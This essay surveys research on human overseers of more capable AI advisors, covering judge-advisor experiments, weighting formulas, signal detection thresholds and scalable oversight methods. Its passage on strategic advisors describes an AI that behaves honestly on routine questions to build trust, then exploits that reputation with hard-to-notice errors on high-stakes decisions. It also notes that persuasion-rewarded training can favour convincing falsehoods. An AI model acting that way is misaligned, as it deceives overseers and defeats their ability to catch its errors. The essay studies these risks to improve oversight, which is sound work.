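# What makes a good human overseer of a more capable AI advisor

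## The overseer's task and the judge-advisor experiment

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person, the overseer, makes the final decision to accept, change or reject an AI system's answers and actions. This is fairly easy when the overseer is more capable in the subject than the system, because the overseer can redo the work and compare the results. It gets hard when the system is more capable and is usually, but not always, right.

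Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, put 192 people in that position. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for finding research subjects, and gave each person four questions with two possible answers apiece. There was one question each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and whether a sentence in Lojban, a constructed language, was grammatical. Participants first answered without help and stated how confident they were. Then they questioned an older OpenAI model and gave a final answer, taking about seven minutes a question. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, was right on exactly three of each participant's four. They told participants that the model was right most of the time, but not always. Without help, participants were right 55 per cent of the time, slightly better than chance.

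A participant who knows no Lojban sees the Lojban sentence, the model's verdict that it is grammatical, and an explanation that reads well. With nothing else to go on, accepting the verdict is the sensible bet. Someone who accepted the model's direct answer every time would get three out of four right. To do better, a participant has to spot the one wrong answer without rejecting any of the right ones. As a group, participants scored 71 per cent, slightly below the 75 per cent they would have scored by always agreeing.

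### Users, professionals and raters

People who use AI systems for their own purposes face this choice every day. Someone asks a chatbot whether a clause in a lease is enforceable, gets a confident answer, and has to decide whether to act on it. A user like this personally suffers the consequences of a mistake and can often put off the decision or ask somebody else.

A professional who signs off on an AI system's work decides on behalf of others, and the law may set requirements for who that professional is. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act obliges organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. Article 14 requires that the human be able to override the system, not just be present. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* calls this a capability standard and doubts that a regulator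 can verify it. Legislators have since postponed the duties for one large group of high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, so organisations have some time to work out what makes an overseer competent.

A rater is an overseer whose judgements a developer collects to train or evaluate a model. No client is waiting for a rater's judgement, and a single mistake does little harm, but mistakes that many raters share do a lot. If raters tend to prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant right ones, training on their judgements pushes the model towards confident wrong answers, which later users then receive.

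In practice these jobs overlap, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight that draws on computer science, psychology and law, says the roles involved remain unclear. The overseer's work is also changing, because many AI systems now act as agents that carry out long chains of actions instead of answering one question. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that nobody can approve every one of those actions. It recommends that people decide at set points, which developers and deployers choose according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. An overseer of agents therefore makes fewer decisions, each with greater consequences.

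### Scalable oversight

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, and they use the same term for methods meant to let a weaker judge reliably supervise a stronger AI system. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions of the problem. Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as how to make good use of limited human oversight in training, and Bowman and colleagues defined it in 2022 as how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The scarce resource thus changed from human time to human ability. Hiring more people helps with a shortage of time, but it helps much less with a shortage of ability unless somebody knows which people to hire.

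People want AI systems most in areas where expert human judgement is unreliable or hard to come by, but they need that same judgement to be confident that the systems stay reliable there. This worry motivates the research, and Recchia and colleagues call it a dependency trap. A good track record in other areas gives only limited assurance, since a model that is excellent at contract law may be poor at Lojban.

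Several proposals try to break the circle by changing what the human judges. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and the human assesses their arguments instead of the underlying task. In recursive reward modelling, people train models to help evaluate other models, in layers that ultimately rest on human judgement. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), which reviews both, finds the evidence for debate mostly theoretical and considers it premature to rank such methods for agents in real use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues on how the chance of successful oversight depends on the capability gap between model and overseer. Debate and recursive reward modelling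 may make the judge's job easier, but it still matters who the judge is because both methods rely on a human in that role.

Two biases add to the difficulty caused by an overseer's lack of knowledge. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes and undervalue information that conflicts with it. The two can reinforce each other in oversight. An overseer who already believes that the model is competent will read its explanation looking for reasons to agree. Recchia and colleagues suspect that even highly trained judges are susceptible to this, because being paid to evaluate a model suggests that the model is good.

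The biases can also pull in opposite directions. If a model contradicts a lawyer's settled view of a case, confirmation bias will push her towards her own view and automation bias will push her towards the model's. So it matters whether an overseer commits to an opinion before or after seeing the model's answer.

An overseer who accepts a wrong answer shows one of these biases only if they had contrary evidence and failed to use it. A participant who knows no Lojban and learns nothing useful from questioning the model does well to accept its answer, even though it will be wrong a quarter of the time. This makes bias hard to measure. In a randomised study cited in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Wang and colleagues had 40 clinicians diagnose knee ligament ruptures from MRI scans, and attributed 45.5 per cent of the clinicians' errors with AI assistance to automation bias. The figure is large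 enough to take seriously, but it depends on how the researchers separated errors the AI induced from errors the clinicians would have made anyway.

### How the judge-advisor experiment works

Psychologists studied people who take advice long before the advisor was an AI system. Their main tool is the judge-advisor experiment, which Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley introduced in 1995. *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017) explains that they did so because existing research didn't fit advice, where one person contributes an opinion and another decides and carries the responsibility. Research on group decisions mostly looked at equal partners who settle on an answer together, and research on individual decisions left other people out. Sniezek and Buckley called the person who decides the judge and the other the advisor, so an overseer is a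 judge in this sense.

In each trial, the judge sees a question and gives a first estimate alone. The judge then receives the advisor's estimate and may revise the first one before giving a final estimate. In some studies, the judge also states a level of confidence or learns the right answer before the next trial.

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked students to estimate the calories in various foods. In their sample trial, a student estimates that an orange has 100 calories, sees the estimates of five advisors (90, 84, 320, 140 and 50), and then gives a final estimate. A computer had drawn the advisors' estimates at random from other people's answers to an earlier survey, and the students knew this. Students earned a small bonus for each final estimate within 15 per cent of the true value. Many judge-advisor experiments also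 use a stored or computer-generated number in place of a live advisor, which is one reason the design carries over so easily to advice from AI.

The usual measure of what the judge did with the advice is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, give a worked example. A judge's first estimate is 150, the advice is 163, and the final estimate is 155. The judge has moved 5 of the 13 units towards the advice, which gives a weight of 5 ÷ 13, or about 0.38. The final estimate is therefore 38 per cent advice and 62 per cent first opinion. A judge who stayed at 150 would have a weight of 0, and one who moved all the way to 163 would have a weight of 1. Values outside that range are possible but unusual. For example, a final estimate of 148 moves away from the advice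 and gives about −0.15. If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero and the trial yields no weight.

The weight of advice measures how far the advice moves a judge's estimate, which can make the estimate better or worse. If the right answer in the example is 160, the judge's error falls from 10 to 5, and adopting the advice outright would have cut it to 3. If the right answer is 151, the same move raises the error from 1 to 4. Whether a weight of 0.38 is too high or too low depends on how good the advisor is compared with the judge, and one trial isn't enough to tell. Over many trials, psychologists have found that people tend to give advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, which they call egocentric discounting.

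Some experiments ask the judge for a choice instead of a number. *Is It Best to Have It All* (Chang, 2014) distinguishes judgement tasks, such as estimating a product's sales, from choice tasks, in which the judge picks one of several options. For choices, researchers usually count how often the judge's final answer matches the advice. Treffenstädt notes that this measure is cruder because its precision depends heavily on the number of decisions. It also counts a match when the judge already agreed with the advisor before seeing the advice. Recchia and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for probabilities before and after the conversation with the model. A participant who goes from 50 to 80 per cent confidence in the model's answer has moved towards it, even if their choice stays the same.

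### What changes when the advisor is stronger

The judge-advisor experiment follows the same sequence of steps as AI oversight on a small scale, but the typical version differs in other ways. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 articles from 2006 to 2020. In the typical laboratory study it describes, students or other laypeople answer a set of quantitative questions, see the opinions of anonymous peers, and revise their answers within minutes. Often the only thing at stake is a small payment.

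Peers are about as accurate as the judge. In the calorie study, the students' first estimates and single estimates from the advisors' pool both missed the truth by 91.2 calories on average. Between equals it makes sense to give both opinions the same weight, and researchers often treat equal weighting as the standard a judge should meet. That standard does not obviously apply to a judge who is right 55 per cent of the time and receives advice from a model that is right 75 per cent of the time. Judges who trust themselves a little too much lose some accuracy when the advisor is a peer, and they may lose much more when the advisor is far better.

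Numbers also allow compromise. A judge torn between 150 and 163 can say 155 and will rarely be badly wrong. *General method*, a chapter of an Oxford thesis on advice-taking, reports that much of the literature relies on such estimates, very often of the dates of historical events. But a yes-or-no question, such as whether a contract is enforceable, has no halfway answer. Himmelstein and Budescu model advice-taking in two stages. The judge first chooses whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and only a judge who compromises then decides how far to move. An overseer who has to accept or reject never reaches the second stage. Skill at blending two estimates, which the classic experiments measure well, may therefore be a poor guide to skill at identifying the answers to reject.

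The assumption most likely to fail is that the advisor is honest. The students in the calorie study had no reason to think anyone wanted to mislead them. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, from the same Oxford thesis, points out that the best strategy for taking advice depends partly on whether the advice is a genuine effort to help. Scalable oversight research, by contrast, often treats the model as powerful but untrusted. A model can mislead without having anything like a wish to deceive. Recchia and colleagues describe a training set-up, due to Roger (2024), in which the model picks a side, argues for it, and is rewarded according to how strongly an evaluator ends up believing that side. This training favours whatever convinces the evaluator, which may be false when the evaluator knows little about the subject.

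An AI advisor also gives reasons, answers follow-up questions and can contradict itself, so an overseer has more to judge it by than the students in the calorie study, who were given only a number. Some participants in the law, medicine and Lojban study caught wrong answers by getting the model to contradict itself, even though they mostly knew little about the subjects.

That last fact matters when choosing an overseer. Choosing people for their domain skill, meaning how well they perform the task alone, makes sense where such people exist and know things the model does not, but it helps less as models improve. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data from an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues and concluded that the human participants had probably done well partly because they knew things the model did not. People will know fewer things that a stronger model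 does not, and in some subjects there may be almost none.

When domain skill is no longer enough, good oversight might depend on personal qualities such as giving advice the right weight, recognizing signs that an advisor knows the subject, checking answers patiently, or judging one's own limits accurately. A person could be strong in one of these and weak in another. Psychologists have measured such traits mostly in people who take advice from their equals, while researchers who test human judges against stronger models have seldom measured much about the judges.

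## How much weight a stronger advisor deserves

When the advice is a number, the right weight depends on how accurate the judge and the advisor are and how much their errors overlap. Suppose both estimate many quantities, and each one's errors average out to zero. Let sj and sa be the standard deviations of the judge's and the advisor's errors, which measure how large those errors typically are, and let r be the correlation between them. If r is 0, the judge's error on a question doesn't help predict the advisor's, while if r is 1, the two always err in the same direction and the advisor's error is a fixed multiple of the judge's.

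A judge who gives the advice a weight of w arrives at

final estimate = (1 − w) × first estimate + w × advice

The two errors mix in the same way, so the average squared error of the final estimate is

(1 − w)²·sj² + w²·sa² + 2w(1 − w)·r·sj·sa

The best w is the point where the slope of this expression is zero:

−2(1 − w)·sj² + 2w·sa² + 2(1 − 2w)·r·sj·sa = 0

Solving for w gives

w = (sj² − r·sj·sa) ÷ (sj² + sa² − 2r·sj·sa)

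Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, trace this result to work by Bates and Granger in 1969 on combining forecasts.

If a judge is typically off by 30 units and an advisor by 10, and their errors are unrelated, the best weight for the advice is 30² ÷ (30² + 10²), or 0.9. The final estimate is then typically off by about 9.5, slightly better than the advisor's 10, because the judge's independent opinion cancels a little of the advisor's error. If the judge instead gives the advice a weight of 0.39, roughly the average in experiments, the final estimate is typically off by about 18.7.

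The exact weight matters much less than choosing one in the right range. Adopting the advice outright leaves this judge only half a unit worse off than using the best weight, and any weight between 0.8 and 1 does at least as well as adopting it outright.

Even the half-unit improvement shrinks and then disappears as the two make more similar mistakes. At r = 0.2, the best weight is about 0.95 and the final error is 9.9. At r = 1/3, the best weight is 1, and the judge's own estimate adds nothing. This always happens when r reaches sa/sj, so the better the advisor, the less correlation it takes. With an advisor who is typically off by 3 units, a correlation of 0.1 is enough. Some correlation is likely when the advisor is an AI model, since the model and the judge may well have learned from the same textbooks.

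Past that point the formula gives the advice a weight above 1 and the judge's own estimate a negative weight. Radchenko and colleagues explain that this can make sense when errors are highly correlated. Both estimates have then probably missed on the same side, the weaker one by more, so the truth probably lies beyond the stronger estimate. But they also find that these weights are unstable, because a small mistake about r or the typical errors changes them a lot. Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero. An overseer who can only guess at r has good reason to do the same and adopt the advice unchanged.

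### Misjudging the gap

Judges rarely know how much better the advisor is. The best-known model of this problem, published by Soll and Larrick in 2009, compares averaging the two estimates with choosing whichever seems more accurate. Averaging usually works better because a judge who chooses may choose wrongly. Choosing works better when the gap in ability is large and easy to see, especially if the judge and advisor share a bias.

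*The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) added a third strategy, in which the judge weights the estimates by how accurate she thinks each one is, and may be wrong. Bednarik and Schultze assume unbiased, independent estimates and measure the accuracy gap as the ratio of the two squared errors. If the judge's typical error is 50 per cent larger than the advisor's, weighting beats averaging even when she misjudges that ratio by 50 per cent in either direction. Averaging is safer only when the gap is small or hard to detect. They also calculate that choosing the better estimate beats averaging once one squared error is more than three times the other, which means a typical error about 1.7 times as large. An overseer of a much stronger AI system is well past that point, so the equal weighting that suits peers is a poor rule for her.

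In the example with errors of 30 and 10, the advisor's squared error is a ninth of the judge's. If the judge thinks it is a third, she gives the advice a weight of 0.75 and ends with a typical error of 10.6, barely worse than the 10 she would get by adopting the advice outright. To give it a weight of 0.39, she would have to misjudge the ratio by a factor of 14 and believe that she was the more accurate of the two. The judge loses little accuracy if she has only a rough idea of how much better the advisor is, but she loses a lot if she is wrong about which of them is better.

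### Accepting or rejecting an answer

An overseer who has to accept or reject can't move nine tenths of the way. Suppose an advisor answers questions with two options and is right with probability p. Deference, which means accepting every answer, scores p. Any other overseer has two rates that matter. The catch rate is the share of the advisor's wrong answers that the overseer rejects, and the false override rate is the share of its right answers that the overseer rejects. With two options, rejecting a wrong answer means picking the right one, so

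accuracy = p × (1 − false override rate) + (1 − p) × catch rate

This is higher than p only if

catch rate ÷ false override rate > p ÷ (1 − p)

For an advisor that is right 75 per cent of the time, the overseer's catch rate has to be more than 3 times the false override rate for overrides to improve accuracy. At 95 per cent it has to be more than 19 times, and at 99 per cent more than 99 times. With more than two options the required ratio is higher, since an overseer who rejects a wrong answer may replace it with another wrong one.

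Suppose an overseer catches half of an advisor's wrong answers and overrides a tenth of its right ones. She raises accuracy to 80 per cent with the 75 per cent advisor, but lowers it to 88 per cent with the 95 per cent advisor. She is equally skilled in both cases, but the stronger advisor gives her more right answers to override and far fewer wrong ones to catch.

People often fail to meet this standard. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether written statements, such as accounts of car accidents, were true. Participants saw the verdicts of a fictitious lie detector that was right either 54 or 89 per cent of the time. To improve on the more accurate detector, they would have had to override its wrong verdicts at about eight times the rate at which they overrode its correct ones, in a task where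 unaided people do little better than chance. Their involvement either worsened the detector's performance or made no difference.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found the same kind of shortfall in ten datasets, which include skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and predictions of rearrest. The AI systems were right 77 per cent of the time overall. Oversight can change the outcome only when the AI's answer conflicts with the person's own, which happened in about a third of cases. These disagreements comprised 21 per cent of all cases where the AI was right and 13 per cent where it was wrong. To do better than always following the AI, people had to reject wrong advice at more than 1.6 times the rate at which they rejected right advice. They rejected 80 per cent of the wrong advice but also 66 per cent of the right advice, a ratio of only 1.2. They got about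 52 per cent of the disagreements right, when siding with the AI every time would have got them 62 per cent.

Some people do outperform their advisor. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. Luck probably explains some of these cases, but real differences between people may explain others.

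### Discrimination and threshold

Two overseers can differ in how well they tell wrong answers from right ones, or only in how readily they reject answers. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes it as a framework for oversight and counts both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors.

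The theory assumes that every answer leaves the overseer with some impression of how wrong it seems. Wrong answers seem more wrong on average, but the impressions overlap, because some wrong answers look fine and some right ones look odd. In the standard version the impressions from right and from wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d prime"). It is the usual measure of discrimination, and one can calculate it from the two rates:

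d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

Here z turns a proportion into the corresponding position on a standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means the overseer can't tell wrong answers from right ones.

The threshold is how wrong an answer has to seem before the overseer rejects it. An overseer with a d′ of 1 might catch 69 per cent of wrong answers and override 31 per cent of right ones. If she required stronger grounds for rejecting an answer, she might catch 16 per cent of wrong answers and override about 2 per cent of right ones, with no change in her ability to tell them apart.

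If all mistakes cost the same, she should reject an answer only when her impression of it is at least p/(1 − p) times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one. Measured from the centre of the curve for right answers, this puts the best threshold at

d′/2 + ln(p/(1 − p)) ÷ d′

An advisor's good record is a reason to demand stronger evidence before contradicting the advisor. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) applies this to alarm-like systems that report either a signal or nothing. A person using such a system should have two thresholds for deciding that a signal is present, a lower one when the system gives an alert and a higher one when it doesn't.

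The table gives the accuracy that an overseer can reach with the best threshold.

| Advisor's accuracy | d′ = 1 | d′ = 2 | d′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 77.7% | 87.3% | 94.5% |
| 95% | 95.0% | 96.0% | 97.9% |
| 99% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |

When an advisor is right 95 per cent of the time, an overseer with a d′ of 1 can improve on its accuracy by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. Her best threshold for overriding it is so high that she catches fewer than 1 per cent of its wrong answers, so she almost always defers. An overseer with a d′ of 3 catches about 70 per cent of the wrong answers while overriding fewer than 1 per cent of the right ones, which cuts the total number of errors by more than half.

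A badly placed threshold cancels the benefit of good discrimination. If these two overseers treated every answer as equally likely to be right or wrong, the first would score 69 per cent and the second 93 per cent, both lower than someone who accepted everything.

A d′ of 3 is hard for people to reach. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces that commercial face recognition algorithms had judged to be the same person. Nine of the twelve pairs each volunteer saw were the algorithm's mistakes. The volunteers' d′ was 1.81 for mistakes that the algorithms make only at lenient security settings, and 1.24 for mistakes that they still make at much stricter settings. Stricter settings leave fewer errors, but the remaining errors involve people who look more alike.

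Reading down the table therefore gives an optimistic picture, because d′ stays constant while the advisor improves. If other AI systems behave like face recognition, a better advisor raises the standard an overseer must meet to be useful and also makes the remaining errors harder to see.

Edakoth and colleagues stress that even untrained reviewers caught about 80 per cent of the hardest mistakes. But the reviewers failed to confirm a third of the true matches. At those rates, they would make the combined decision more accurate only if fewer than about 70 per cent of the matches they received were genuine. The reviewers may have been unusually quick to decide that a pair showed different people, since most of their pairs did, and the researchers had deliberately picked difficult pairs.

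### When mistakes differ in cost

An airport that wrongly questions a traveller loses a few minutes, while one that admits an impostor may lose much more. When the losses differ like this, the best threshold changes, and the overseer should multiply p/(1 − p) by the loss from overriding a right answer and divide by the loss from accepting a wrong one. The same correction applies to the bar for doing better than deference, if one counts total loss instead of mistakes. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets the best threshold in the same way, using how common the signal is and the ratio of losses to gains.

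Even a weak overseer can reduce losses when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than overriding a right one. Suppose an advisor gives 1,000 answers, 950 of them right, and that accepting a wrong answer loses 19 units while overriding a right one loses 1. Accepting every answer therefore loses 50 × 19, or 950 units. An overseer with a d′ of 1 should use the neutral threshold, midway between the curves for right and wrong answers. She will then miss about 31 per cent of the wrong answers and override about 31 per cent of the right ones, losing roughly 586 units. That is more than a third less than deference loses, although she judges only 69 per cent of the answers correctly and the advisor gets 95 per cent right.

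Comparing the harm from each kind of error can also show that extra caution isn't worthwhile. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models, acting as overseers, audit restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. Some recommendations came with a detailed account of the checks that the recommending system had supposedly made. With this account, the overseers' rate of missed errors fell from 1.4 per cent to zero, but their rate of rejecting correct recommendations rose from 39 to 60 per cent. Chen and colleagues calculate that, when half of the recommendations are wrong, the trade is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least about fifteen times as harmful as a false rejection. For an advisor that is right 95 per cent of the time, the same change in rates would be worthwhile only if a missed error were at least about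 285 times as harmful.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* defines effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and a count of correct decisions is a poor measure of severity.

### Errors that cluster where they matter

Treating every missed error as equally harmful assumes that the advisor's mistakes fall evenly across important and trivial decisions. Suppose instead that an advisor handles 1,000 decisions, getting 990 routine ones right and all ten major ones wrong. An overseer who always defers is 99 per cent accurate but prevents none of the serious harm. A second overseer catches five of the ten major errors but wrongly overrides 5 per cent of the routine answers, so her accuracy is below 95 per cent. If a major error does a thousand times as much harm as a false override, she nearly halves the total harm, yet a ranking by accuracy would place her below the overseer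 who always defers.

An advisor's errors can cluster in major decisions without any intent. Major decisions are often unusual, and an advisor that has learned mostly from ordinary cases may fail on unusual ones.

A strategic advisor would produce the same pattern on purpose. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust an agent whose motives are uncertain. The agent can demonstrate reliability only through its actions, so it benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information. In some situations it then benefits from exploiting that reputation. An advisor with bad motives thus has reason to behave exactly like an honest one while little is at stake.

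With such an advisor, a long run of correct routine answers is weak evidence about p in the cases that matter. An overseer who raises her threshold after every correct answer becomes easiest to deceive when the advisor has the most to gain from deceiving her. A separate, lower threshold for high-stakes decisions is safer, but it only partly solves the problem, because a strategic advisor would also choose errors that the overseer is unlikely to notice, which lowers her d′ in the same cases.

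### Why scepticism is not enough

Hiring sceptics doesn't necessarily improve oversight, because an overseer's general scepticism or trust affects her threshold for overriding the advisor, not her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A sceptical overseer catches more errors but also overrides more right answers. Whether that helps depends on how accurate the advisor is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A trusting overseer overrides less often, and if she always defers, the organisation gets the same decisions it would get without her.

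Ordinary measures of reliance make it easy to confuse relying on an AI too little with relying on it too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out a contradiction in earlier research. When people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, researchers conclude that people rely on the AI too little. But the same researchers often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which they call relying on the AI too much.

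Guo and colleagues separate two kinds of loss by comparing a real person with an ideal decision-maker. When the person and the AI disagree, the ideal decision-maker sides with the AI as often as the person does, but on the best-chosen questions. The gap between their scores is the person's loss from misjudging when to side with the AI. The loss from relying on the AI too little or too much is what the ideal decision-maker could still gain by siding with it more or less often. Guo and colleagues also set a minimum for useful oversight, which is the score from always following whichever source is better on average. When the AI is the stronger advisor, this is the score from always deferring to it.

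Thresholds are also easy to move. In the restaurant audits, the overseers' accuracy fell from 80 to 70 per cent with the more detailed accounts, while their sensitivity (d′) stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. The overseers were AI models, so the result can't show how people would react, but it shows that a change of threshold can look like a loss of ability.

Berger and colleagues shifted people's threshold for siding with the AI by changing the procedure. In the new procedure, a person and the AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. That second person sided with the AI in 71 per cent of the disagreements where it was right and 53 per cent of those where it was wrong. When people received the advice directly, the rates were 34 and 20 per cent. Both sets of rates imply a d′ of only 0.4 to 0.5. The new procedure raised accuracy in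 disagreements from about 52 to about 62 per cent, which is what siding with the AI every time would have achieved. With a d′ of 0.4, even the best threshold would reach only about 63 per cent.

So an organisation can correct much of the harm from a bad threshold by changing its instructions or procedures, but that will mostly bring its overseers up to the level they would reach by simply deferring to the advisor. Doing much better takes discrimination, which is the trait to look for when choosing overseers. But someone who discriminates well with one advisor may do much worse with another. On the hardest face pairs, reviewers had a d′ of 1.44 with one algorithm and 1.06 with another of similar accuracy.

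## How people weigh advice from humans and from AI

In most judge-advisor experiments, people move less than halfway towards the advice. Bailey and colleagues (2023) combined 53 articles, with 129 data sets and 17,296 participants, in a meta-analysis and found that people gave advice a mean weight of 0.39. The mean was 0.48 when people had reason to think the advice was good, 0.37 when they had no information about its quality, and 0.32 when they had reason to think it was poor. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, point out that information about the advice's quality was the only unique predictor of the weight.

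Judges treated an unknown advisor almost like a bad one, and they were cautious even with good ones. A weight of 0.48 is about right for a peer but far too low for a much stronger advisor. Bailey and colleagues could code the actual accuracy of the advice for only about a third of their results, so they left accuracy out of their main analysis.

Bailey and colleagues found that age, gender and individualism did not predict how much weight people gave advice. This was a coarse test because they compared whole samples. They asked, for instance, whether samples with more women had higher mean weights, which can easily miss differences between individuals. They did not analyse the judge's expertise or personality. Schultze and Chen (2025) have since compared German and Chinese participants on a task designed to study cultural differences. The Chinese participants took more advice, mainly because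 they more strongly preferred to average it with their own estimate.

The true mean weight may be below 0.39. Studies that found low weights seem to be missing from the literature. A statistical test for publication bias was positive, and a standard correction added eight hypothetical studies, all on the low side. Researchers also usually record negative weights as zero, which raises the mean slightly.

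But discounting can disappear outside the usual laboratory task. Løhre and Halkjelsvik studied a Norwegian game show in which contestants estimate quantities such as how far a cow walks in 24 hours, with up to 100,000 kroner (about $10,000) at stake. Across 147 pieces of advice, the mean weight was 0.58. The stakes may not be the reason, since contestants chose when to ask for advice and often had to respond in front of the people who gave it. Their estimates hardly improved after advice, and averaging would have done little better. Løhre and Halkjelsvik also cite a study by Pálfi and colleagues in which general practitioners gave a weight of 0.54 to an algorithm's estimates of cancer risk in hypothetical patients.

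### Why the mean misleads

A mean of 0.39 suggests a person who moves about two fifths of the way towards each piece of advice. Many people do nothing of the kind. Weights tend to cluster at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between, and Himmelstein and Budescu note that the zeros pull the mean down a lot. In their two-stage model, where a judge declines, adopts or compromises,

mean weight = chance of adopting + chance of compromising × average weight when compromising

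Judges with the same mean weight of 0.39 can therefore behave very differently. One may always move 39 per cent of the way to the advice, while another adopts the advice on 39 per cent of questions and ignores it on the rest. In the example where the typical error is 30 for the judge and 10 for the advice, the judge who always compromises is off by 18.7. The judge who adopts or ignores the advice is off by about 24 if she picks the questions at random. If she somehow adopted it on exactly the questions where her own estimate was worst, she would be off by only about 13, assuming that her errors follow a bell curve.

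In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis presented in 2026, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied this model to over 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Overall, people compromised most often and fully adopted advice fairly rarely, but studies and participants varied a great deal, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. Rarely adopting advice is reasonable when it comes from peers, but an overseer should adopt a much stronger advisor's advice most of the time, so the classic experiments contain relatively little of the behaviour she needs.

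Some cases in which judges give advice zero weight are also harmless. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed an experiment on distances between European capitals and found that when advice was close to judges' first estimates, they discounted it mostly by not changing their estimates at all. A judge who says 1,000 kilometres and hears 1,010 loses very little by keeping the first estimate, yet the trial counts as a complete rejection. When the advice was further away, discounting came mainly from judges who moved towards it but not far enough.

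### Why people discount advice

Ilan Yaniv's explanation is that judges know the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons for the advisor's. Yaniv and Milyavsky write in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments* that an outsider sees the two opinions as being on an equal footing, but the judge does not, because she can find much more support for her own.

If this is right, people should discount advice less when they have few reasons of their own. The meta-analysis fits that prediction: when judges knew nothing about the advisor's quality, the mean weight they gave advice was 0.35 for questions with a definite answer and 0.55 for uncertain or subjective ones. People should also discount less when they are given the advisor's reasons, but the evidence for this is weaker. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), 118 students answered 2,828 multiple-choice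 questions across 25 academic subjects, with advice from an early GPT model. Adding a written justification did not significantly change how much weight they gave the advice. Nor did the correctness of the advice, which is more worrying for oversight. Perhaps the students couldn't follow the justifications well enough to benefit from them, but an overseer of a stronger model will often be in the same position.

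Lack of access to reasons also doesn't fully explain which advice people dismiss. Yaniv and Milyavsky asked 170 students for the dates of 24 historical events, then showed them two, four or eight other students' estimates. The students concentrated on estimates near their own and ignored distant ones, although they couldn't see the reasons behind any of them. Dropping outliers is a good strategy when they are far from the group's consensus, but the students mistakenly measured distance from their own estimates. This habit is harmful when the advisor is much stronger, because the advice will be furthest from the judge's first estimate mostly when that estimate is badly wrong.

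Another explanation for underweighting advice is that people think they are better than their advisors. Schultze, Gerlach and Rittich (2017), in *Some People Heed Advice Less than Others*, tested this in three studies with 793 participants. The advisor was a real person with the median accuracy in an earlier sample, so on average participants should have given the advice about half the weight. They gave it between 21 and 24 per cent. Participants who rated their own competence higher gave the advice less weight, with a correlation of −0.35 in the first study and −0.39 in the second.

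However, people gave these ratings after the task, so those who had ignored the advice may have been justifying themselves. In the third study, Schultze and colleagues collected the ratings before showing any advice. Self-rated competence still helped explain why assertive, independent people took less advice, but it explained much less than before, and only in one of two tasks.

A feeling of superiority also can't fully explain why people discount advice. In the second study, participants rated the advisor about as competent as themselves (3.62 versus 3.58 out of 7, on average), yet they gave the advice a weight of only 0.21 and their own opinion the remaining four fifths.

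Jaquiery argues in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* that discounting advice may be a sensible defence. Participants in an experiment would earn more by taking more advice, but outside the laboratory some advisors are careless or dishonest, and trusting too easily can do serious harm. In Jaquiery's evolutionary simulations, a tendency to discount advice can evolve under conditions that nearly always hold to some degree when people take advice. People with this tendency would carry it into the laboratory, where nobody is trying to mislead them.

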